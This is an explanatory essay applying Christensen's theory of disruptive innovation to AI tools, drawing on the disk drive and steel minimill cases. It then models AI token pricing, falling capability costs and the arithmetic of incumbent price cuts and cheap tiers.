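# Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma Applied to AI Tools: How Cheaper Entrants Move Upmarket and Why Incumbents Respond Late

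## What Christensen's theory says

Disruptive innovation is a theory of how established companies lose their markets to smaller newcomers. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed it in the 1990s, largely from the history of computer disk drive makers. He wanted to know why well-run companies failed even though they listened to their customers and spent heavily on new technology, and he concluded that these habits were part of the cause.

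In Christensen's theory, an incumbent is a company already established in a market, with customers and profits to protect, and an entrant is a company new to that market. An entrant can later become an incumbent. Several disk drive firms, for example, entered with one generation of product and were incumbents when the next arrived.

### The disk drive industry

A friend advised Christensen to study disk drives because their generations are short, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies. Christensen reports in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that seventeen firms made up the industry in 1976, and that by 1995 all of them except IBM's drive operation had failed or been acquired. Another 129 firms entered during that period, and 109 of them also failed.

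Christensen first guessed that the technology moved too fast for anyone to keep up, which he called the technology mudslide hypothesis. To test it, he built a database of every disk drive model that every company in the world introduced between 1975 and 1994, and identified who had led each change. The hypothesis was wrong, because established firms led whenever a new technology gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, chiefly capacity and recording density, however difficult or expensive the change was. Experts estimated that IBM, Control Data and three other pioneers of thin-film disks each spent more than eight years and $50 million on them. Of the sixty or so firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to compete by using thin-film heads, an equally demanding technology, in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

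The leading disk-drive makers lost to products that were technically easier to build. Between the late 1970s and the 1990s, entrants built smaller drives, mostly from standard parts, as disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. The 14-inch drives went into mainframes, whose makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes (MB) of capacity. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 MB, so mainframe makers had no use for them. The entrants sold them to makers of minicomputers, which were too small to house a 14-inch drive. These buyers paid more per megabyte than mainframe makers did because they valued the small size.

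The capacity of 8-inch drives then rose by more than 40 percent a year, while the capacity in a typical mainframe rose by about 15 percent. At those rates, a 40 MB drive takes about ten years to meet the needs of a buyer who starts out wanting 300 MB, but less than seven for one who starts out wanting 150 MB, so 8-inch drives could serve the least demanding mainframe buyers first. By the mid-1980s they were replacing 14-inch drives in lower-end mainframes. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model, the rest were about two years late, and all of them eventually left the industry. The late 8-inch models performed almost exactly as well as the entrants' models of the same year, so the manufacturers that released them did not lack the skill.

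The same thing happened one size down. Christensen compared typical drives of 1981, when the 5.25-inch design had been on sale for less than a year:

| | 8-inch drive (minicomputers) | 5.25-inch drive (desktop computers) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
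| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |

A minicomputer maker would have cared only about the first three rows, while a desktop computer maker cared about the other three. The small drive cost a third less per unit but four times as much per megabyte.

Seagate, the entrant that introduced the 5.25-inch drive in 1980, delayed its own 3.5-inch drive because its existing customers didn't want it. By early 1985 its engineers had working prototypes, which its marketers showed to those customers, including IBM. The customers wanted 40 or 60 MB for their next desktop machines, but the prototype held only 20 MB and cost more per megabyte. The program manager cut the sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project. Two years later Conner Peripherals began shipping 3.5-inch drives, mainly for portable computers, and took in $113 million in its first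 year. By the time Seagate followed in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of 3.5-inch drives. In Christensen's judgment, Seagate's executives had read their existing market very accurately, but it was the wrong market for predicting demand for the new drive.

In one transition, an established firm beat the entrant. Prairietek, the entrant, brought out a 2.5-inch drive in 1989. Within two years Conner, by then the established firm, had 95 percent of that market and Prairietek was bankrupt. The notebook computer makers who wanted the drive were already Conner's customers, so Conner had good reason to make it. The 1.8-inch drive came next. Its largest early use was in portable heart monitors, and by 1995 entrants held 98 percent of its sales. Shrinking the disk was a similar engineering step both times, but different customers wanted the result. An observer could have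 checked in advance who wanted each drive, though Christensen did so in retrospect, already knowing who had won.

### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

Christensen called the first kind of change a sustaining innovation, meaning an improvement, small or large, that makes a product better to the incumbent's existing customers. Examples include the fifth blade on a razor and the thin-film head. In a disruptive innovation, an entrant starts in a neglected part of a market with a product that most of the incumbent's customers consider inferior, then improves it until mainstream customers switch. Most dramatic breakthroughs are sustaining in this sense, although people often call them "disruptive".

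The process depends on products improving faster than customers' needs grow, which Christensen claims happens in most industries. Eventually some customers have more performance than they can use, a state known as overshoot, and an entrant whose product is merely good enough can sell to them. In *Foundations for Growth* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2002), Christensen and two co-authors advised managers to go through a market tier by tier and ask whether customers still pay extra for further improvement. If they do, they are not yet overserved, and a worse product at a lower price will not win them. Customers can also be overserved on one measure and still pay for improvement on another. In the late 1990s, investors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on online exchanges for steel and other commodities, hoping to displace traditional distributors, but steel buyers kept paying premiums for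 reliable supply.

An entrant can start in one of two places. One is a low-end foothold, among existing customers who get more than they need and would accept a lesser product at a lower price. Discount stores began this way, with paint, hardware and kitchen utensils that shoppers could choose without a trained salesperson. Steel minimills also started at the low end. Besides overserved customers, the entrant needs a business model that earns a decent return at the lower price, because a company that only sells at a loss cannot keep raising money to move upmarket.

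A company gains a new-market foothold by first selling to people who bought nothing before because existing products were too costly or too hard to use. Xerox sold large, expensive copiers to corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league organisers made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies began selling personal copiers to such people, and gradually built a major position in Xerox's own market. A new-market foothold therefore requires a substantial number of non-buyers. Christensen and his co-authors judged in 2002 that online stockbrokers passed this test because they let people of modest means trade for themselves, but that online banks failed it because almost everyone who might want a bank account already had one.

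The disk drives fit the new-market description better than the low-end one, although Christensen had not yet drawn that distinction in 1997. Minicomputer makers had been unable to use 14-inch drives at all, so they were not overserved buyers.

### How the theory developed

The idea first reached managers through a magazine article, *Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995). It opened with a list of leading companies that had missed a change: Goodyear and Firestone with radial tires, Xerox with small copiers, and Sears with Wal-Mart's kind of retailing. Joseph Bower, a Harvard colleague of Christensen's, had studied how large firms decide what to fund. *The Innovator's Dilemma* followed two years later with the full disk drive study and more cases from other industries.

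The theory began as an observed correlation, that incumbents did well at sustaining innovation and badly at disruptive innovation. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a history of the theory by its own proponents, describes how researchers added an explanation in stages. Interviews with disk drive managers showed that budgeting inside large firms favoured projects with high margins and known customers, even where senior managers wanted something else. Other researchers had argued that customers limit what a firm can do because it depends on their money. Mathematical models by the strategy scholar Ron Adner and his collaborators then helped to explain why entrants move upmarket while incumbents retreat, since both find more attractive profits further upmarket.

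*The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with the consultant Michael Raynor in 2003, made two changes to the theory. It added the new-market foothold, because some entrants had not started at the bottom of an existing market. It also replaced "disruptive technology" with "disruptive innovation", because the novelty often lay in how a company made money. The same technology can therefore be disruptive to one firm and sustaining to another. The internet, for example, let catalogue retailers do more of what they already did profitably, but it did not do the same for shops with aisles and sales staff.

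The term "disruption" became popular, and people often used it more loosely than the theory allows. Christensen and his co-authors counted 66,773 general-interest articles that used the terminology between 1993 and 2016, against 133 academic articles in management. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, a 2015 restatement of the theory in the *Harvard Business Review*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald complained that people now said "disruption" whenever an industry was shaken up and an incumbent stumbled. By their stricter standard, even Uber did not qualify, because it began with ordinary taxi customers.

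In Christensen's theory, disruption is a process, so a product can't be judged disruptive or not from a single point in time. When Netflix launched in 1997, it mailed films to customers, who waited days for them. This suited film enthusiasts but not the typical Blockbuster customer, who rented new releases on impulse. If Netflix had kept serving only enthusiasts, Blockbuster could reasonably have ignored it. Netflix became a threat once streaming let it serve Blockbuster's core customers. The pace of disruption varies with the technology. The personal computer maker Compaq took only 12 years to match the revenue of DEC, the leading minicomputer company, while comparable changes in the steel industry took more than 40.

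Christensen and colleagues also hold that an entrant can be disruptive without succeeding. Many internet retailers of the late 1990s set out on a disruptive path, and most of them failed. Christensen and colleagues do not count these failures as evidence against the theory, which in their account predicts little about who will win inside a foothold. This is reasonable as a matter of definition, but it means the theory has to be tested on its other predictions, about how incumbents respond and which kinds of entrant have better odds. Some of these could be proved wrong. For example, the theory predicts that entrants who attack an incumbent directly with a better product will usually lose, and in the disk drive study only 6 percent of them succeeded.

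### The four-part test

The 2015 article contains no checklist, but its summary of the theory yields four questions, and each AI case in the sections that follow has to answer them:

1. Did the entrant start in a foothold, either low-end or new-market?
2. Was its product worse at first, in the eyes of the incumbent's mainstream customers?
3. Did it climb towards those customers while staying cheaper?
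4. Did the incumbent give ground instead of fighting?

An observer can answer the first two questions early, sometimes on the day a product launches. The other two take years to answer, so they may still be open for a case that is under way. Scholars have long argued over whether anyone can recognise disruption before it is complete, and the test does not settle this.

The fourth question needs the most care because an incumbent's early and forceful response has two possible explanations. The simplest is that the entrant was never disruptive, since the theory expects incumbents to defend their best customers vigorously. But the incumbent may instead have recognised the pattern and tried to break it. Managers have had almost thirty years to read Christensen, and Andy Grove used the theory to launch ventures of his own as chief executive of Intel.

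The test also needs a named incumbent. "Is this product disruptive?" has no answer until one adds "to whom?"

### Who sells what in AI

Most of the AI products discussed here run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write text and code and, increasingly, to take actions such as running software. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Frontier models are expensive to train, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep theirs on their own or their partners' computers and charge for access.

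An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded and run by anyone with the hardware. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released well-known examples. Open weights change price competition because any hosting company can offer the model, subject to its licence, without paying to train it. A model can be both "frontier" and "open-weight", since the first term describes capability and the second describes access.

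Model makers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. They quote prices per million tokens, normally with a higher rate for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use, because it may write several times as many tokens as another model to finish the same job, or fail and have to start again. Buyers of 5.25-inch disk drives faced the same ambiguity, since they could compare drives by unit price or by price per megabyte.

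Business software has mostly used seat pricing, in which the customer pays for each person who uses the product, typically by the month. The alternatives are usage pricing, in which the customer pays for the amount used, and outcome pricing, in which the customer pays for the tasks completed. The choice matters more once software does some of the work itself, since a customer who needs fewer people also needs fewer seats.

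Some companies make models and others build tools on top of them. A tool builder takes a model and adds what a particular job requires, such as a code editor or a connection to a law firm's documents. It often rents the model by the token, so the model maker's price is part of its costs. These groups overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools that compete with those of their own customers, and some tool builders have begun training models. A company can also be both an incumbent and an entrant. OpenAI is an incumbent relative to a firm that offers a cheap open-weight model, and an entrant relative to a firm that has sold office software for thirty years.

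## How low-end entrants improve and move upmarket

Christensen draws largely on the American steel industry to explain why entrants with a profitable business at the bottom of a market usually move upmarket rather than stay there. In steel, small, cheap mills took over one product after another from the 1960s onwards.

### The steel minimills

An integrated steel mill makes steel from iron ore in blast furnaces. A minimill melts scrap steel in an electric furnace, which requires a much smaller plant. Fenton's *Iron and Steel*, a history of American steel prices, dates the first minimills to 1965. They concentrated on cheap, simple products for nearby customers. According to *The Rise of Minimill Steel Producers in Italy and Spain, 1950–1990*, scholars broadly agree that minimills were able to enter the market because integrated mills stopped making some of these products, which earned them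 so little.

Scrap contains impurities, so the early minimills struggled to make steel of consistent quality. Reinforcing bar, or rebar, was the one product where this hardly mattered, because builders bury it in concrete. *The Innovator's Solution* puts the integrated mills' gross margin on rebar (the part of the price left after the direct cost of making it) at about 7 percent. Minimills could make it for about 20 percent less, so the integrated mills let the business go and used the capacity for something better. The minimills then improved their steel and started on the next product, and the same thing happened again:

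| Product | Integrated mills' gross margin | When the last integrated mill left |
|---|---|---|
| Rebar | 7% | 1979 |
| Angle iron, thicker bars and rods | 12% | 1984 |
| Structural beams | 18% | mid-1990s |

Each time the integrated mills retreated, their average margin rose. If a mill sold equal amounts of all three products, its average margin would be a little over 12 percent. Without rebar the average would be 15 percent, and with beams alone it would be 18 percent. The mill would be much smaller by then, but dropping its lowest-margin product would never have looked like a mistake.

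To make beams, Nucor, the best-known minimill company, joined with the Japanese firm Yamato Steel to build a mill in Arkansas that could produce 2.8 million tons a year, according to ASM International. At about the same time, Nucor began making sheet steel, the integrated mills' main business, using a new process that casts steel in thin slabs, which need less rolling. Fenton dates the first such plant to 1989. Within seven years Nucor had a second plant and 7 percent of the North American sheet market, according to Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption*, a summary of Christensen's account.

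Electric furnaces made 35 percent of American steel in 1991, according to the scrap recyclers' trade association ISRI (1991). ISRI's *Mini-Mills on a Roll* gives 45 percent for 1999 and 57 percent for 2006, and Shortform puts the minimills' share at nearly two-thirds by 2017.

Minimills moved upmarket more slowly and less completely than short versions of the story suggest. Christensen and his daughter Ann said in a keynote speech covered by Digital Commerce 360 that minimills had become dominant in every category of steel. But 55 years after the first minimills opened, Fastmarkets' *SSS 2020* (2020) still listed the sheet for car roofs and hoods, where any surface flaw shows, among the integrated mills' last strongholds. The chief executive of Steel Dynamics, a minimill company, hoped its new $1.9 billion plant in Texas would be the first of its kind to make that sheet.

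### The price umbrella

The margins explain why the minimills did not stop at rebar. If a quantity of rebar sold for $100, an integrated mill with a 7 percent margin would spend $93 to make it. A minimill with costs 20 percent lower would spend about $74, for a margin of about 26 percent. This agrees with *Disruptive Innovation Theory*, a summary of the steel case that puts the minimills' early margins above 20 percent.

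The minimills could earn this much because integrated mills were still selling rebar. While buyers needed some of the expensive mills' output, the price had to cover those mills' costs, and a minimill could win an order by charging slightly less. This protection is called a price umbrella. It disappears when the last high-cost producer leaves, because the remaining companies all have similar costs and can only undercut each other. *The Innovator's Solution* reports that the price of rebar fell by 20 percent after 1979. In the invented example, the price drops to $80 while the minimill still spends $74, so its margin falls back to 7 percent and customers get the whole benefit of its cost advantage.

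A minimill in that position can restore its margin by moving to a product that integrated mills still make. If it keeps its 20 percent cost advantage in angle iron, where the integrated mills earn a 12 percent margin, its own margin is about 30 percent. Christensen and colleagues generalised the argument in 2015. They observed that a foothold usually attracts several similar entrants, which all do well while the incumbent's higher costs keep prices up. Once the incumbent gives up the market, some entrants fail, and the better ones improve their products and move up to markets where high-cost competitors still set the price.

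Published prices only partly support this account. Fenton's yearly figures are list prices for hot-rolled bar, a close relative of rebar. The list price rose from $14.01 per hundred pounds in 1979 to $16.20 in 1980, and reached $24.10 in 1985. In 1987 it dropped 29 percent, to $17.12, largely because the figures began measuring something different. The major mills had stopped revising their quoted prices in 1984, and in 1987 the trade newspaper *American Metal Market* replaced those prices with the minimills' quotes, which were closer to what buyers paid. The series also switched to a different type of bar that year.

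Fenton adds that discounts were common in the late 1970s and early 1980s, while minimills were taking over the market for bar. Actual prices therefore probably slipped further below list prices over several years, including years when integrated mills were still selling bar. That decline would be more gradual than the sudden collapse described in *The Innovator's Solution*, and the figures aren't enough to confirm a 20 percent fall in any particular year.

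Other evidence suggests that minimills struggled once they mostly competed with each other. In 1991 ISRI quoted a minimill executive whose company had to run around the clock, 168 hours a week, "in order to survive". Another industry member expected the lowest-cost producer to be the survivor. Construction was in a slump at the time, so competition was not the only cause. In 1997 a sales manager at Nucor-Yamato told Modern Steel Construction's *Steel Mill* that average mill prices for structural steel were no higher than ten years earlier. This is a seller's claim, but it covers the decade in which the integrated mills were leaving that market.

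### When an entrant catches up

Whether an entrant can serve the next tier depends on how fast it improves and how fast that tier's needs grow. Let the entrant's performance be P and rise by r units a year. Let the tier need a performance of D, and let that need rise by d units a year. After t years the entrant offers P + rt and the tier needs D + dt. The two are equal when

t = (D − P) / (r − d)

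If the entrant starts below the tier's needs and r is not greater than d, it never catches up. Here are some invented numbers for an entrant that starts at P = 150 and improves by r = 14 a year:

| Tier | Need today (D) | Yearly growth in need (d) | Years until the entrant is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 160 | 4 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| Mainstream, if needs grew faster | 160 | 12 | 10 / 2 = 5 |
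| Demanding | 170 | 14 | never |

The mainstream and demanding tiers start only 10 units apart, so they would look almost equally exposed in a snapshot of the market. Growth in need makes their exposure differ. It also makes forecasts fragile, because when r and d are close, a small error in either changes the forecast by years.

When performance grows by a percentage each year, as disk drive capacity did, the wait is t = ln(D/P) / ln((1 + r)/(1 + d)). This formula gives the ten-year and seven-year waits for the 8-inch drives.

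Christensen's theory assumes that products usually improve faster than customers' ability to use the improvements. *Opportunity and Threat of Disruptive Technologies* argues that this happens because people can rarely change their lives fast enough to use every improvement. Companies also overshoot customers' needs because they pursue more demanding customers who pay higher prices. How often overshoot happens is disputed. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the experts it consulted seldom found it in Christensen's own cases.

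### What customers will pay for, and what it costs

The formula gives the point at which an entrant's product becomes good enough, but customers may still prefer to pay more for a better one. Ron Adner's *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002) models this choice. Each customer in the model has a minimum level of performance, below which a product is useless to them. Above it, each further improvement is worth less to them than the last. As both products improve well beyond the minimum, customers give less weight to the difference in performance and more to the difference in price.

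Adner then asks how the preferences of two groups of customers relate. "Preference overlap" is the extent to which they value the same improvements. If there is little overlap, each technology keeps its own customers however fast it improves. "Preference symmetry" is whether each group values the other's kind of performance equally, and disruption happens when they don't. For example, extra capacity made the 8-inch disk drive useful to mainframe makers, but no amount of extra capacity would have fitted a 14-inch drive into a minicomputer. The 8-inch drive could therefore enter the 14-inch drive's market without losing its own customers to the larger drive.

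A simplified version of the condition fits on one line. Let v be the most that a customer would pay for the incumbent's extra performance. The customer switches if the entrant's product is cheaper by more than v. If the incumbent cuts its price all the way down to its cost, the entrant can still win the customer only if

incumbent's cost − entrant's cost > v

In a hypothetical example, the incumbent spends $80 per unit and the entrant spends $60. The incumbent's better product is worth an extra $10 to mainstream customers and an extra $30 to demanding ones. Because the cost gap is $20, the entrant can win the mainstream customers but not the demanding ones. Improving the entrant's product reduces the extra value customers see in the incumbent's, but it may also raise the entrant's cost. If a slight improvement raises that cost to $75 per unit, the cost gap shrinks to $5. The entrant then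 loses the mainstream customers unless the incumbent's product is worth less than an extra $5 to them.

*Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (Adner and Zemsky, 2005) models competition between firms. In the model, the threat of disruption depends on how fast the technologies advance, how many firms use each one, how large the market segments are and whether firms can charge different customers different prices. An entrant that must charge everyone the same price has to cut the price for its original customers to attract mainstream ones, so it will do this only if the mainstream market is large enough to make up for the loss. An earlier working paper of the same title also includes marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, as a factor. It concludes that a shift to disruption lowers prices and leaves society better off overall.

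The steel industry shows that an entrant can lose its cost advantage after moving upmarket. In the early 1990s, Nucor's sheet minimill had a 17 percent cost advantage over a low-cost integrated plant, according to figures from the steel consultancy WSD published by AIST, the steel technologists' association. By January 2014, a typical American sheet minimill spent about $557 a ton, against $455 for an integrated plant with its own iron ore. The main cause was the cost of scrap and other metal inputs, which rose from $105 to about $395 a ton. When scrap was cheap and made up 55 to 60 percent of a minimill's costs, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, had warned that its price was bound to rise when demand picked up.

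### The falling cost of AI capability

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, which helps cheap entrants move upmarket. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) measured this using tests that many models have taken: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the American mathematics contest AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). They calculated the cost of running each test by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price per token available at the time. This accounts for models that are cheap per token but use many tokens.

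Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score on the science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software data also suggested a decline but were much more limited. These rates apply to models that offered the best value at the time. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found a similar pattern using a different method in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They studied weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Holding capability, speed and other features constant, they found that the price of using AI fell by 71 percent a year. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. Buyers evidently took most of the gain as better models, whereas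 overserved customers would have taken it as lower prices.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the decline came almost entirely from new models. Developers rarely change a model's price after launch, and the prices of heavily used models rose about as often as they fell. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026, both after a low launch price had won users.

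Simple list prices fell more steeply, but they are harder to interpret. The median price in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The models on sale in those two years were very different, and prices also varied widely at any one time, from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens.

### What could speed up or stop the climb in AI

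Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold fall in cost each year to better methods, including better training data. Their estimate allows for cheaper hardware and uses open-weight models to limit the effect of competition on margins. Entrants can get many of these methods for free, because when a developer publishes a technique or releases a model's weights, others can use them without paying for the failed experiments that came before. A minimill company had to build a new plant for each move upmarket, but an AI developer can apply many improvements to the computers it already has.

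Entrants can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is a form of distillation. The entrant puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so it pays for the answers instead of working out how to get them. Gundlach and colleagues name distillation as one possible reason why the cost of high scores fell fastest. On the science test, the cost of a score in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, against 1.7 in the lowest range. Distillation raises r in the formula while the entrant is far behind, but raises it much less once the entrant catches up and has no better model to learn from.

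By November 2025 the market roughly fit the pattern of the steel story. On the science test, most of the best-value models at low and medium spending were open-weight, while closed models made the fewest errors. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives a later example of the trade-off in a blog post that draws on figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 on a general capability index, against about 60 for the leading models, and cost about 60 percent less per task.

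Low-end entrants could stop moving upmarket if customers' needs grow as fast as the models improve. OpenRouter's data suggest that this depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues tracked how quickly a frontier model loses its share of each kind of work as newer models arrive. It lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but its share of translation did not decline. Programmers seem to keep finding uses for better models, so their needs grow quickly. Translation customers' needs seem to have stopped growing, although these customers may also have stayed with an older model because they saw no reason to compare.

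Across all uses, buyers on OpenRouter responded strongly to capability. With price and other features equal, a model one standard deviation more capable than another had about fifteen times the share. A 10 percent higher price was associated with only about a 7 percent lower share. The real effect of price may be larger, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture. These buyers can also switch models very easily, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts.

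The other obstacle is cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test, even though prices per token mostly fell. The best models were larger and wrote far more text while working through a problem. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. An entrant that reaches the top tier the same way will also have to pay these costs, which may leave it little of its price advantage. Progress in mathematics and software depended much less on higher spending, so cost was a smaller obstacle in programming, where buyers abandoned older models fastest.

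## Why an incumbent cannot simply cut its price

Software companies have far more room to cut prices than the integrated steel mills had with rebar, which cost the mills nearly as much to make as buyers paid. Suppose an incumbent charges $100 a year for a seat that costs $20 to provide, and an entrant offers a weaker AI tool for $40. The incumbent could match that price and still make money, but its profit per seat would fall from $80 to $20, so it would usually earn less than if it did nothing. These figures are invented, but a gross margin of about 80 percent is ordinary for subscription software.

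### The price anchor

An incumbent's existing high price constrains what it can charge for anything similar, an effect called a price anchor. Customers come to see that price as fair, contracts keep it in place, and investors expect the margin it brings.

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) used telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 to ask people to judge invented business decisions. In one, a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and 82 percent of respondents called it unfair. Respondents generally judged a new price against the most recent one, unless the seller had clearly presented that earlier price as temporary. The researchers argue that a price becomes the reference because it is normal, so even one that buyers resented at first can come to seem right.

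Customers also object less when a seller ends a discount than when it raises its price above list by the same amount. In one version of a survey question about a scarce car, a dealer who had been selling at list price began charging $200 more, and 71 percent of respondents objected. In another version, a dealer who had been selling at $200 below list went back to list price, and 42 percent objected. An incumbent that cuts its list price from $100 to $40 and later wants to return to $100 is like the first dealer. A discount from a list price of $100 is easier to withdraw, so it is the safer response to an entrant that may not last.

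The respondents also thought a company could fairly keep its price when its costs fell. Customers may therefore tolerate a $100 price even if AI makes the product cheaper to run. Existing customers have more reason to complain if the incumbent offers newcomers nearly the same product for $40, because they can compare the two prices. Kahneman and colleagues expected disputes about fairness mainly in such cases.

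The respondents were householders judging shops, employers and landlords, and a corporate purchasing department may care less about fairness. The anchor can also weaken with experience. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) treats people's experience of a market as a reference point for their judgments, which suggests that buyers used to falling prices will come to expect them. AI developers can partly avoid the anchor by giving a new model a new name and a new price. Most of the price decline that Zhang and colleagues measured came about this way.

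Contracts keep the old price in force for longer. A customer who has agreed to pay $100 for three years does not benefit from a lower list price until renewal, unless the contract has a most-favoured-customer clause, which entitles the buyer to any lower price the seller gives someone else. If a third of customers renew each year, a cut to $40 lowers the average margin per customer from $80 to $60 in the first year, $40 in the second and $20 in the third. Contracts also delay the benefit of a cut, because customers who cannot leave yet don't need a lower price to stay.

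AI companies that charge by usage have looser ties to their customers. Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue that way in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can use less or leave at short notice. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before first selling shares to the American public.) At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter alone. The company has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

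Investors also give the incumbent a reason not to cut its price. If they value the company at 20 times its yearly margin, each customer is worth $1,600 to shareholders at the old price and $400 at the new one. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. At a margin below 35 percent, PitchBook's estimate of fair value fell by 70 to 81 percent. These estimates come from one firm's model, which depends on a forecast of revenue in 2030.

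Investors have been more forgiving of a company that is still growing fast. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its revenue still rose 47 percent, to $17.0 billion. The valuation that investors were discussing fell at about that time from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The price cuts were probably a small factor, because Anthropic had just reported an operating loss caused mainly by costs other than the price cuts, and technology shares were falling.

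### What a price cut has to achieve

Before any cut, the incumbent earns a margin of $80 on each of its N customers. At $40 it earns $20 on each, so it needs 4N customers to make the same profit, or three new ones for every existing one. If p is the old price, q the new price and c the unit cost, then

new customers needed per existing customer = (p − q) / (q − c)

which is 60 / 20 = 3 in the example. An incumbent that already serves more than a quarter of all possible customers cannot reach 4N, however attractive the new price is.

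A company may also cut its price simply to keep the customers it has. If it holds the price at $100 and loses a fraction L of them, it earns (1 − L) × $80 × N. If it cuts to $40 and keeps everyone, it earns $20 × N. The cut is the better choice only if

L > (p − q) / (p − c)

which is 60 / 80, or 75 percent. The incumbent has to expect that three out of four customers would otherwise leave.

Both results depend heavily on the size of the cut and the unit cost:

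| Change to the example | New customers needed per existing one | Expected loss that justifies the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 75% |
| Cut to $70 is enough | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Unit cost is zero | 1.5 | 60% |
| Unit cost is $50 | No number is enough | Never |

The second row matters most in practice. The entrant's tool is weaker, so the incumbent seldom has to match its price exactly. If customers would pay $30 extra for the better product, the incumbent can keep them by charging $70. It can afford this defence while its product is clearly better, but as the entrant improves, customers will pay less extra and the necessary cut approaches $60.

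The calculation assumes that a price cut keeps every customer and that the entrant doesn't cut its own price in response. If 10 percent of customers leave despite the cut, the threshold rises from 75 to 77.5 percent. The calculation also counts customers rather than usage, which is right for seats because a business needs only so many of them. A company that sells tokens needs four times the volume to earn the same revenue, but its existing customers may buy some of the extra tokens. Price cuts are therefore much more likely to pay off for model makers than for sellers of seat-priced software, provided that demand for tokens responds to price.

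Entrants usually take customers gradually, which further weakens the case for a price cut. Suppose an incumbent that holds its price loses a fifth of its remaining customers each year. For every 100 customers at the start of a year, holding the price earns 80 × $80 = $6,400, while cutting it keeps all 100 customers but earns only 100 × $20 = $2,000. Holding the price also earns more the next year, when the same comparison applies to fewer customers. Ignoring interest, an incumbent that never cuts its price stays ahead in total profit for 15 years compared with one that cuts at the start.

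When customers leave faster, the better choice depends on how far ahead the managers look. If half of the remaining customers leave each year, holding the price earns $4,000 in the first year, compared with $2,000 for cutting it. Over four years, though, holding the price earns $7,500, while cutting it at the start earns $8,000. Managers who repeat the one-year comparison every January would never cut, which in this case would be a mistake. Christensen and colleagues describe the same reasoning when they say that replacing an old business model can take decades, because the profit from one more year with it outweighs any proposal to write it off. Department stores were still operating more than 50 years after the first discount store opened.

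### A cheap tier beside the main product

An incumbent can keep its main price and sell a lower-priced version, or cheap tier, beside the main product, as Intel did with its Celeron processors. Suppose the cheap tier sells for $40, costs $10 to provide because it does less, and attracts new customers equal to half of N. Each new customer brings in $30 after costs, for a total of $15 × N.

Some existing customers will trade down, and the incumbent will then earn $30 on each of them, where it used to earn $80. This is cannibalization, in which sales of a company's new product replace sales of its own more profitable one. If a fraction x of existing customers trades down, the incumbent loses $50 × x × N. The tier pays as long as $15 exceeds $50 × x, so x must be below 30 percent. In general, let m be the margin on the main product, k the margin on the cheap tier, and g the number of new customers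 as a share of N. The tier pays if

x < g × k / (m − k)

The incumbent has to guess g in advance, and if the guess is wrong, so is the calculated limit on trading down. If the tier attracts new customers equal to only a quarter of N, the limit falls to 15 percent. If the cheap version costs as much to run as the main one, $20, the limit falls to about 17 percent. The cost of building and marketing the tier lowers the limit further.

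The limit applies only to customers who would otherwise have stayed at $100. Suppose 10 percent of N were about to leave for the entrant and the cheap tier keeps them. Each one brings in $30 that the incumbent would have lost, so the gain rises to $18 × N, and up to 36 percent of N can trade down on top of those who were leaving. An incumbent can count the customers who trade down but cannot observe how many of them would have left, so supporters and opponents of a cheap tier can interpret the same sales figures differently.

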